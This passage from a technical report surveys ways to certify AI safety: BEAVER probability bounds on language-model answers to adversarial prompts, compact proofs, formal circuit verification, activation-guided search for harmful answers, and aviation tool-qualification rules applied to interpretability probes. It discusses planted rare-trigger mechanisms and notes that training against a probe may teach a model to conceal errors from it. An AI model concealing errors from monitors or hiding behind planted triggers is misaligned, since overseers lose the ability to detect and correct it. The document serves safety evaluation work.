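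The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. The mathematics is exact, but p is estimated from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network to save time has no certificate. Text needs a different form of noise, such as deleting or replacing words, because words don't have brightness values that can be adjusted as they can in images.

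### Why a language model needs a different question

These methods are far from able to prove that a language model never leaks an identifier, whatever the request. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier which can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of 20 tokens. A verifier that uses the model's internals can rule out many inputs together, as linear bounds do for images, but the smallest language model in the experiments below has about 50,000 times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers.

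Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a limited number of states that existing algorithms can check. Their translation covers a single-layer transformer, and the automaton only approximates it.

Developers can also verify a small network that works alongside the language model. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses classifiers that could screen a chatbot's input, for example to catch medical questions that call for caution. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The benchmark's developers generate paraphrases of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use a verifier to try to prove that every point in the box receives the right class. The proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box or the language model that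 produced the numbers.

A more promising approach is to keep the language model but verify it on a single fixed prompt. The task is then to find the total probability of the answers that satisfy the specification. The probability of each answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, explore only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a fixed number or until they cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 90 per cent. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, then calculates how likely the model is to produce, say, a biased text. The calculation is exact only for the texts explored. If each step keeps 90 per cent of the probability, ten steps keep 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and an unlikely but harmful answer may be among the texts left out.

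### How BEAVER bounds the answers to one prompt

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also explore the most probable text first, but their tool keeps account of everything it has not explored. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable answer that the tool has not yet resolved.
3. If that answer is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add each longer answer to the list.
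4. If it is finished, let the oracle decide whether it satisfies the specification.
5. Repeat until every unresolved answer is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until the budget of model runs is used up.

At any point, the probability of a satisfactory answer is at least the total probability of the answers that the oracle has accepted, and at most that total plus the probability of the unresolved answers. For example, if answers with a combined probability of 0.60 satisfy the specification, answers with 0.05 violate it, and 0.35 remains unresolved, then the model satisfies the specification with a probability between 0.60 and 0.95.

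If the certifier requires 0.99, the tool can stop and certify the prompt as risky, because the upper bound of 0.95 is too low. If the certifier requires only 0.90, the tool can't yet decide. To certify the prompt as safe, it must find satisfactory answers with a combined probability of at least 0.90. Both bounds are sound after every step, and more work can only bring them closer together.

A toy example in the paper shows that rejecting bad answers early can change the verdict. A model has to write a command that lists the files in a folder, and the specification forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the model, the bounds on the probability that it complies are 0.58 and 0.91, so the prompt is open at a threshold of 0.90. But the model begins with a forbidden command 17 per cent of the time, and nothing it adds later can make those answers comply. If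 the oracle rejects them at the first word, the upper bound drops to 0.83 and the prompt is certifiably risky, with three fewer runs.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs. An answer never becomes more probable as it grows longer, so any verifier must extend every unfinished answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those. To save memory, it discards very improbable tokens but counts their probability as unresolved, which keeps the bounds sound.

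### Three tasks and five models

A 2026 revision of the paper tests open-weight models on three tasks. In the privacy task, a model sees five names with their email addresses and has to complete a sixth. It fails if it outputs an address from the Enron archive. In the second, it continues a C or C++ program, and a rule-based detector looks for insecure code. In the third, it continues a provocative sentence, and another network, Detoxify, scores the text for toxicity. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each task and put adversarial instructions before the requests.

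The threshold was 0.90 throughout. BEAVER ran the model at most 500 times per prompt for privacy and 2,500 times for the other tasks. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left open.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
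| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across all five models, BEAVER certified safety for 43 per cent of the privacy prompts but only 14 per cent of the code prompts and 15 per cent of the toxicity prompts. Part of the difference comes from the models, since three of them produced toxic text most of the time. But for 46 per cent of the code prompts, BEAVER could not prove the model either safe or unsafe.

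Answer length explains much of this. Privacy answers had at most 16 tokens, and BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 runs of the model per prompt. In the other tasks, answers had up to 32 tokens, and BEAVER needed hundreds to more than a thousand runs per prompt, which took about two minutes.

Safe answers can also be harder to certify than harmful ones. Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on the final answers of two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In 301 cases, one model's written reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could certify only one of the resulting answers as safe. A refusal can be phrased in many ways, each too improbable for the tool to explore.

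At this threshold, a model can break the rule in one answer out of ten and still be called "safe". The hospital wants fewer than 1 leak in 100,000 letters, so the unresolved probability would have to be below 0.00001. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, it still averaged 0.15 after about 6,100 runs per prompt. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took five to seven times as many runs.

Developers can make the problem much easier by having the software always pick the most probable token. The main results allow the model its full range of answers, but with this change each prompt has exactly one answer, so no prompt is left undecided. BEAVER then certified Qwen3-4B as safe on 215 of the 300 code prompts and risky on 85. In this setting, however, the search amounts to running the model once and checking its output.

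### How much the guarantee adds to sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a verifier that draws random answers and adds up their probabilities. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the model runs. On privacy, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed about 13 times as many runs.

This comparison slightly favours BEAVER, because the sampling verifier also has to be certain. A tester who accepts a small risk of error can often finish much sooner. If a prompt met the 0.90 requirement, the chance of two random answers both violating the specification would be at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Two violations in two attempts are therefore strong evidence that the prompt is risky. BEAVER's guarantee is most useful when answers are short, when the result is close to the threshold, or when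 a certifier needs a figure without sampling error.

To generalise beyond single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger collection of adversarial ones. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for every model. The paper's introduction extends this figure to all three tasks, but the detailed results do not support that, since the lowest bounds are 27 per cent for code and 14 per cent for toxicity. These figures are all lower bounds on the share of risky prompts, and they do not show that the other prompts are safe, because many of those are open.

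### What a certificate of this kind omits

A BEAVER bound covers one exact prompt. It no longer applies if a user adds a comma, because the model may then assign different probabilities to its answers. As with Lumos, the figures for a collection of prompts hold only for that collection.

Long answers are the most serious obstacle for the hospital. Suppose its assistant gives the most probable token a probability of 0.9 at every step. After 66 tokens, even the most probable draft has a probability below 0.001, the tolerance in the code and toxicity tasks, so BEAVER would stop before it had finished a single letter. Limiting the length does not solve this, because the tool treats an answer that reaches the limit as complete. A check that stops after 32 tokens would miss a name that leaks in the thirty-third.

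The experiments also leave out tools. An assistant that searches patient records writes different text depending on what the search returns. To cover such an assistant, a verifier would need either the probability of every possible search result, which the model does not provide, or a separate proof of the claim for each result. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so an outsider cannot run it on a model whose provider does not reveal them.

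The oracle can be wrong as well. In an earlier set of toxicity tests, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the Detoxify score at which text counts as toxic. Raising this cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one model from 243 to 201 out of 318. Each count is correct for the definition of toxicity its cut-off sets, but neither accounts for text that Detoxify misjudges.

Rounding affects these bounds too. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run, between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts changed category because the serving software returned slightly different probabilities. The bounds are sound only for the probabilities the tool received, so a certifier should ask for a margin here as well.

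The hospital could still use BEAVER for part of its problem if it changed the design. Ordinary software could fill in most of the letter from a template and use the model only for short items, such as the name of the clinic the patient should attend. The possible answers would then be short enough to explore almost completely, and the hospital could check the prompt for each record in a test set. The free text about the patient's condition would still need another kind of evidence.

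## Use partial knowledge of the internals to obtain guarantees

The verifiers in the previous section use a network's weights but no explanation of how the network works. Engineers who understand part of the mechanism may be able to cover many inputs with one argument. But because interpretations of networks are usually incomplete and sometimes wrong, researchers have looked for ways to use them in proofs without having to trust them.

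### From an interpretation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of all possible input sequences.

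The researchers took one model apart, then confirmed that the others work the same way:

1. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence.
2. The head copies what it attends to, meaning that it raises the score of that number in the output. This works for all but the smallest numbers, roughly 0 to 6.
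3. Everything else contributes little. This includes the order of the numbers and a direct path by which the last number affects the output without passing through the head.

For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 38, the head gives about 92 per cent of its attention to 40, 8 per cent to 38 and almost none to the others, so 40 easily gets the highest score. The sequence 39, 40, 39, 39 is harder because 40 gets only 53 per cent of the attention and the three 39s share the rest. By the average figures in the paper, 40 then leads by about 1.5 points. The direct path, which is unimportant according to the interpretation, contributes scores of around 2.5, so it could decide the answer.

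A proof has to allow for this, so Gross and colleagues set the unexplained remainder to whatever values would most favor a wrong answer. A sequence counts as proved only if the model still gives the right answer. Otherwise it counts as an error, even though the real model may well get it right.

The proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights in a network of this design. The researchers use their interpretation of the network only to write a fast program, so a mistaken interpretation would make the bound uselessly low but not false.

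The slowest program uses no interpretation and runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. A faster one, which the paper calls cubic, relies on the head's output being a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 38, the numbers 12 and 7 are distractors. If the model answers correctly when both distractors are 12, when both are 7, and when further copies of 40 or 38 replace them, it also answers correctly when they are 12 and 7. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³, or about 262,000.

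Sub-cubic programs avoid checking even these combinations of three. Since small numbers get hardly any attention, a program can treat all sufficiently small distractors as one case and assume the most harmful of them. It can also calculate the worst effect of the direct path once for each possible output, instead of for every pair of largest and last number.

| Proof | What it takes from the interpretation | Operations | Accuracy proved |
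|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model, and that order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention rises with size and hardly depends on the last number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The accuracy figures are averages over the 151 models. The sub-cubic result depends on an algebraic trick, without which the same program proves only 34.9 per cent accuracy. For example, suppose a score is the sum of y and −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding the two terms separately, as interval arithmetic does, gives a minimum of 0 − 10.1 = −10.1. If the program first moves the average of the second term, −y, into the first, y and −y cancel and the minimum is −0.1.

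For this network, the shorter proofs have no practical use. A tester who tried 1,000 random sequences and found one error could claim at least 99.5 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. The case for compact proofs is that brute force quickly becomes impossible as sequences get longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences, while the computation needed for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the sequence length.

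The bound can also be used to test the interpretation. Many of the short proofs treat the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number. Gross and colleagues found that the more closely a model fit this description, the higher the accuracy such a proof could guarantee, without the proof being any longer.

Researchers need tests of this kind. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two research groups whose explanations of the same model were apparently valid but contradicted each other. They compare four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs promising. A proof might not have settled that dispute, but an explanation that supports a strong bound has at least passed a test that its supporters could not bias in its favour.

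### Why worst-case errors grow

The attention pattern in these models depends on the product of several matrices. Replacing the product with its strongest component, which represents the size of each number, loses very little, because that component is about 620 times as strong as the next. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save more work, and each simplification introduces only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof gave no useful guarantee of the model's accuracy.

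Suppose a calculation adds 100 terms, each wrong by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total is typically wrong by about 0.1. In the worst case, all the errors point the same way and the total is wrong by 1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if somebody shows that the errors cancel. The gap widens with more layers: if each layer could at worst triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by about 59,000.

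Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability tools will not remove the obstacle, because there would be no hidden structure to find. Their experiments cover only one-layer models on a toy task, and they leave networks with MLPs to future work. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with assumptions about typical behaviour, which would produce a useful number but no longer a proof.

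### Proving that a circuit agrees with the network

Researchers can also prove properties of a circuit instead of the model's accuracy. They usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, but a circuit that matches the network on every sampled input may still differ from it on inputs between them.

For example, consider a circuit that keeps the first ReLU of the previous section's network, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and sets the second to zero. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the network and the circuit both return 0.1. If each input may move by up to 0.1, the inputs could become 0.4 and 0.5, where the network still returns 0.1 but the circuit returns 0. If each input may move by only 0.05, x₂ never exceeds x₁, so the network and the circuit agree exactly throughout the region.

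In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automate this kind of check. They combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that their outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of each other throughout the region. To find a circuit, their program starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement.

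They compared this with the same procedure using sampled inputs, on image networks like those in the verification competition. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and filters (small pattern detectors) for the other datasets. Each figure below is an average over 100 circuits.

| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Time to find a proved circuit |
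|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits all match the network throughout the region, because the program accepts only circuits that do. The more important result is that in all four datasets, more than half of the sampled circuits fail to match the network somewhere in the region. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, which explains why it is popular.

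The values that replace the removed components also matter, because zeros and averages may both produce a combination of activations that the network would never reach by itself. Hadad and colleagues therefore also tried to prove agreement for all the values that the removed components can take on inputs in the region. Circuits that the program had found using zeros passed this test 38 to 58 per cent of the time, and those found using averages passed 33 to 63 per cent of the time.

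A circuit can also contain parts that do nothing. For example, in a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, the two ReLUs cancel, so both can be removed together. But a program that tests the three terms one by one will keep them all, because removing any single term changes the result. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem when it requires agreement over both the inputs and the replacement values, provided the activations satisfy certain conditions.

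Proving that a circuit agrees with the network does not show that the network is safe, because a faithful circuit reproduces the network's errors. If the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, so does the circuit. To certify a safety property, a certifier could combine the proof of agreement with a proof about the circuit. For example, if the circuit's output never exceeds 1.4 in some region and the network's output always stays within 0.05 of it, the network's output never exceeds 1.45 there. However, the verifier has to process the whole network to prove the agreement, so for a single property it would usually be simpler to verify the network directly. Using a circuit makes sense if the certifier wants to prove several properties with it, or wants to know how the network reaches its answer. This approach also works only for networks that verifiers can handle, which excludes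 language models.

### Proving that a circuit does not depend on one example

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Researchers find the circuit for "dog" using a collection of dog pictures, and swapping a few for equally good ones can produce a different circuit. An auditor would then have reason to doubt that the circuit represents dogs at all. The paper's "certificate" is a mathematical guarantee that the result is stable, not a certifier's decision.

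The method borrows from randomised smoothing, with deleted pictures in place of noise. It works with any program that finds circuits:

1. Delete each picture from the collection with a probability of 60 per cent.
2. Run the program on the pictures that remain and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Include a component if the evidence shows that the program selects it more than 95 per cent of the time, exclude it if the program leaves it out more than 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise make no decision. Undecided components stay out of the circuit.

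If someone swaps one picture, the method still deletes that picture in 60 per cent of the runs, so the swap can affect at most 40 per cent of them. A component that the program selected in 95 per cent of runs before the swap will still appear in at least 55 per cent, which keeps it in the majority.

This modest guarantee covers only one insertion, deletion or substitution, the most that the experiments' settings allow. By the reasoning above, a component keeps its majority after such a change but might fall below 95 per cent, and the method would then exclude it. The paper is also inconsistent about the limit. The stability claim in its introduction covers up to r changes, but its theorem covers fewer than r, which means none when r = 1. A certifier would want the authors to resolve this before relying on the result.

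The method scales to much larger networks than verifiers can handle, since it only has to run the circuit-finding program many times. Anani and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two standard image classifiers, using 100 classes from the ImageNet collection. For each class, they kept only its circuit, set the other components to zero and measured how often the remaining network recognised pictures of that class. With the best way of scoring components, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 86 per cent for ordinary circuits to 96 per cent for stable ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel, it rose from 62 to 94 per cent. The paper's reported gain of up to 91 per cent is relative and comes from a different scoring method, with which accuracy rose from 19 to 37 per cent.

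The full network recognises only 9 per cent of the ImageNet-A pictures, so the circuit outperforms it. This is weak evidence that the circuit is better, because each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class, and a network stripped of everything except its "dog" components will tend to answer "dog". Anani and colleagues report that the stable circuits do worse on pictures of other classes. The accuracy gap also means that the circuit and the network give different answers on at least 85 per cent of these pictures. A circuit can therefore be very stable and still be a poor guide to what the network does, which is the fault that Hadad and colleagues set out to exclude. Conversely, a circuit that provably agrees with the network on certain pictures might look quite different if the researchers had started with others.

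Stability is not a safety property either. If the hospital's engineers found a stable circuit for patients' names, they would know that their result did not depend on one example letter, but not whether the assistant leaks names or has another way to produce them.

### Searching for harmful answers with a direction that may be wrong

A language model is too large for the proofs above, but partial knowledge of its internals can help find bad answers. BEAVER checks the most probable answers first, so if a model nearly always refuses a dangerous request, BEAVER may use its whole budget on refusals and never reach the rare harmful answer.

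Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the model's activations to decide where to look. Their method handles one prompt at a time:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from a model without restrictions.
2. Record the activations of the model under test on these answers, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in activation space that should point towards harmful text.
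3. Give every unfinished answer a score, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of how closely its activations align with this direction. Short answers get a small bonus so that the search does not abandon them too early.
4. Extend the answer with the highest score by each of its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens.
5. Let the oracle judge each new answer. If it is harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it, since further text cannot undo the harm.
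6. After half the budget, complete the most promising answers with the most probable tokens and add any further harmful ones to the total.

The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer because the oracle has judged every answer in it, the probabilities come from the model itself, and no answer counts twice. If the direction were meaningless, the search would find fewer harmful answers and the bound would be lower, but still sound.

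Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, for the ingredients of an explosive. The oracle checked each answer for any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful answer, which gave an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the probability of one. The guided search proved that this probability is at least 4 in 10 million when the model picks its tokens at the standard setting. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower bound was only 3 in 100 trillion. In one experiment, the search also found a rare opening token after which the model gave a harmful answer. Random testing would almost certainly have missed it. Developers can use such discoveries in further training.

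For Llama, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound, so the experiment shows that a harmful answer is possible but not how likely it is. Neither lower bound is high enough to refute a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers are harmful. The oracle is also crude, because it counts an answer that names a chemical in a warning as harmful. The main experiments compare the guided search with random sampling but not with a search that ranks answers by probability alone, so it is unclear how much the activations contributed.

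### Unreliable search with a reliable check

An interpretability tool is probably safest in a certification when something else confirms each of its findings, which is how Nazeri and colleagues use their direction. Probes and similar tools have a mixed record, but that matters much less here because the certifier has to trust only the check, which is often far simpler than the tool. For example, one multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 times 97, even if someone guessed the factors. The hospital could use a direction associated with other patients to search for requests that cause leaks. If the assistant produces a neighbour's telephone number, a clerk can confirm the leak without understanding activations.

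If the search finds no harmful answers, the certifier has nothing to check. The model may be safe, or the direction may have pointed the search the wrong way. A lower bound of zero is compatible with any probability of harm, so a bound of this kind can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. To treat an empty search as evidence of safety, the certifier needs to know how often the tool misses harmful answers, so the tool's reliability matters again.

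Compact proofs also pair a fallible guide with a dependable check, but they can establish good behaviour because the check covers every sequence and counts those that the interpretation explains badly as errors. Similarly, Hadad and colleagues could use any method to propose circuits, since the verifier examines the whole region. An untrusted tool can therefore support a claim of safety only where a sound method accounts for everything the tool left out. Nobody can yet do this for large language models except in narrow cases, such as short answers to a fixed prompt.

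### Estimating rare outcomes from the weights

If worst-case assumptions make proofs about large networks useless, researchers can aim for a good estimate instead. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. They call this mechanistic estimation.

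For example, if a single neuron's input z follows a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by averaging the neuron's output over 10,000 random inputs would take much more work and typically be off by about 0.006.

For a whole network, the method starts with a formula for the distribution of the inputs and carries an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer. The simplest versions track averages, variances and how much neurons vary together. More accurate versions add higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. At each layer, the program calculates how the weights and then the nonlinear function change these quantities. The estimate is the average at the last layer.

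This works well for wide networks with random weights, because each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, whose sum roughly follows a bell curve. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof assumes that the nonlinear functions are polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

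The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the final step so that the network outputs whether a value exceeds 3, and estimated how often this happens using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. With that much arithmetic, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and was better than the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million. A developer who could do this for a real system could estimate the chance of a disaster that had never occurred in testing, and train the system to make it less likely.

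An estimate of this kind is weaker than a proof, and in one respect weaker than random sampling. A proof holds without exception for the network being certified. A 95 per cent confidence interval from sampling also applies to that particular network, and its 5 per cent risk of error comes only from the random choice of inputs. Wu and colleagues guarantee only that their error is small on average over networks with random weights, so it could still be large for the network being certified, and the calculation does not show whether it is.

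That is a serious limitation, because trained weights are not random. A developer might have planted a mechanism that responds to one input in a million, and an estimate that assumes contributions are unrelated could miss it. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and deliberately manipulated ones as open problems, and expect that solving them will require information about how the network was trained. They conjecture that, given such information, reasoning from the weights can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

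The hospital could not use the method even if its assistant were a wide random network, because the calculation requires a formula for the distribution of the inputs, and nobody has one for referral letters.

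## Decide what an interpretability tool must be shown to do

A search that finds no harmful answers supports a safety claim only if the certifier knows how often the search misses them. Engineers who certify aircraft software face the same problem, because they depend on compilers, code checkers and test programs that can also be wrong. They address it through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can be trusted for the specific way its output is used in a certification.

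### Tool qualification in aviation

The aviation standard for qualifying software tools is DO-330, the companion to DO-178C. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, it applies when a developer uses a tool to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies the tool's output. An engineer who checks every result by hand can use an unqualified tool.

If nobody checks a tool's output, how rigorously the tool must be qualified depends on the damage its errors could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, also from a vendor, lists three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools such as compilers, whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could put a fault into it. Criterion 2 covers tools that could only fail to detect a fault, but whose results the developer also uses to justify cutting back other checks or development steps. Criterion 3 covers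 tools that could only fail to detect a fault and whose results are not used in that way.

Suppose a tool checks a program for possible divisions by zero. If engineers use it only to replace reading the code for such divisions, criterion 3 applies. If they also leave out the code that would catch a division by zero in flight, criterion 2 applies, because there is one less safeguard against an error the tool misses.

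The criterion and the software level, from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones, together determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What a tool error could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a fault (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Let a fault pass while the developer reduces other checks (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
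| Let a fault pass (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives the same assignments and matches tools qualified under the previous standard to the current levels.

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains why criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 for the most critical software. DO-178C relies on a series of checks to catch errors, and a developer who claims credit under criterion 2 removes one of them. At TQL-5, users mainly have to show that the tool meets their needs in the environment where it will run. TQL-4 also requires a full description of what the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description. A developer who lacks this material can still qualify the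 tool at TQL-5, but cannot then use it to justify dropping other checks.

Each qualification covers one use of a tool. The user writes down what the tool has to do in Tool Operational Requirements, checks that they are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and tests the tool where it will operate. LDRA notes that aviation authorities require this for every project, regardless of any general certificate from an inspection company such as TÜV. If a previously qualified tool or its surroundings change, the FAA expects the user to analyse the effect. For a probe, the surroundings include the model, because a model with new weights may represent the same information in a different direction.

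### Road vehicles and the draft standard for AI

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 also takes into account whether somebody would notice a tool's error. Engineers first decide whether the tool could introduce a fault or fail to detect one. If it could, they rate their confidence that they would prevent or catch the error as high, medium or low. The result is a tool confidence level:

| Could an error matter? | Confidence in catching it | Tool confidence level |
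|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other levels, the standard offers four methods: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the vendor developed the tool, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. It favours the last two where a failure would be most dangerous. DO-330 covers only testing of the tool itself, according to TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026).

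The road-vehicle scheme fits a hospital leak alarm well, because clerks who compare every draft with the patient index would catch many of the leaks the alarm misses. It is harder to apply to a tool for detecting hidden objectives. Engineers can claim high confidence in catching that tool's errors only if they have another way to find hidden objectives, and then they would have little need for the tool.

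Both schemes also assume that a tool behaves predictably. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a workshop presentation to developers of safety-critical Linux systems, Charrier (2026) argues that AI results are probabilistic and do not really fit qualification. He asks how the AI was trained and whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives or explain its decisions. Until the standard changes, he wants a person to remain involved. The workshop's host, the ELISA Project, likewise reports a working assumption that developers should claim no credit for AI output in the meantime.

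Charrier's question about false positives and false negatives matters more for probes than his point about determinism. A logistic regression with fixed weights gives the same score for the same activations, apart from rounding, but it is hard to define the correct score. An engineer can test the requirement "flag every line longer than 80 characters" on any program, but testing "flag every deceptive answer" requires a reliable way to tell which answers are deceptive.

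An international specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, may eventually fill this gap. Its scope, as given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling* mentions an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. But the specification is still a draft, and Reynolds & Moore (2026), a firm that ran a webinar on it in June, warned that its content might change. A draft amendment to the railway software standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026), also covers AI support tools. It addresses validating their output and the independence of the people involved, and emphasises tracking versions, which is difficult when the tool runs in the cloud and its provider keeps updating it.

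### Three uses of one probe

Suppose the hospital's engineers train a probe on the assistant's activations to detect when the assistant is deliberately concealing a surgical error. Neither DO-330 nor ISO 26262 has a rule for probes, so the table applies DO-330's criteria by analogy. It assumes that concealment is as serious as a level B failure, which can badly injure or kill a few people.

| Use of the probe | What a miss would do | Criterion | Level |
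|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest tests: testers try requests with high scores as well as everything they had already planned | Lose a chance to find a problem | None | None |
| Add an alarm: clerks examine the drafts it flags, all other checks continue, and the hospital claims credit for the alarm | Let a concealed error pass | 3 | TQL-5 |
| Replace evidence: the hospital drops its other tests for a hidden objective because the probe finds nothing | Let a concealed error pass with fewer checks left to catch it | 2 | TQL-4 |

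The probe is the same in all three rows, and a team can move from one row to the next without deciding to. For example, testers who are short of time may start to skip requests with low scores. They are then treating a low score as evidence that a request is harmless, so the probe needs qualifying even though its official purpose is still to suggest tests.

The second row covers a probe that runs during acceptance testing. If the probe also runs in the live system, it is part of the product, and the hospital has to certify it like any other monitor. An alarm that automatically blocks drafts can also do harm, for instance by delaying a discharge letter that a family doctor needs that day.

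Developers might also train the assistant until the probe's score drops. This falls under criterion 1 because the probe's output then shapes the weights, and the assistant may learn to conceal errors from the probe. At level B, this use requires TQL-2. The probe's score is also no longer reliable evidence about the new model, because the developers trained the model to score low.

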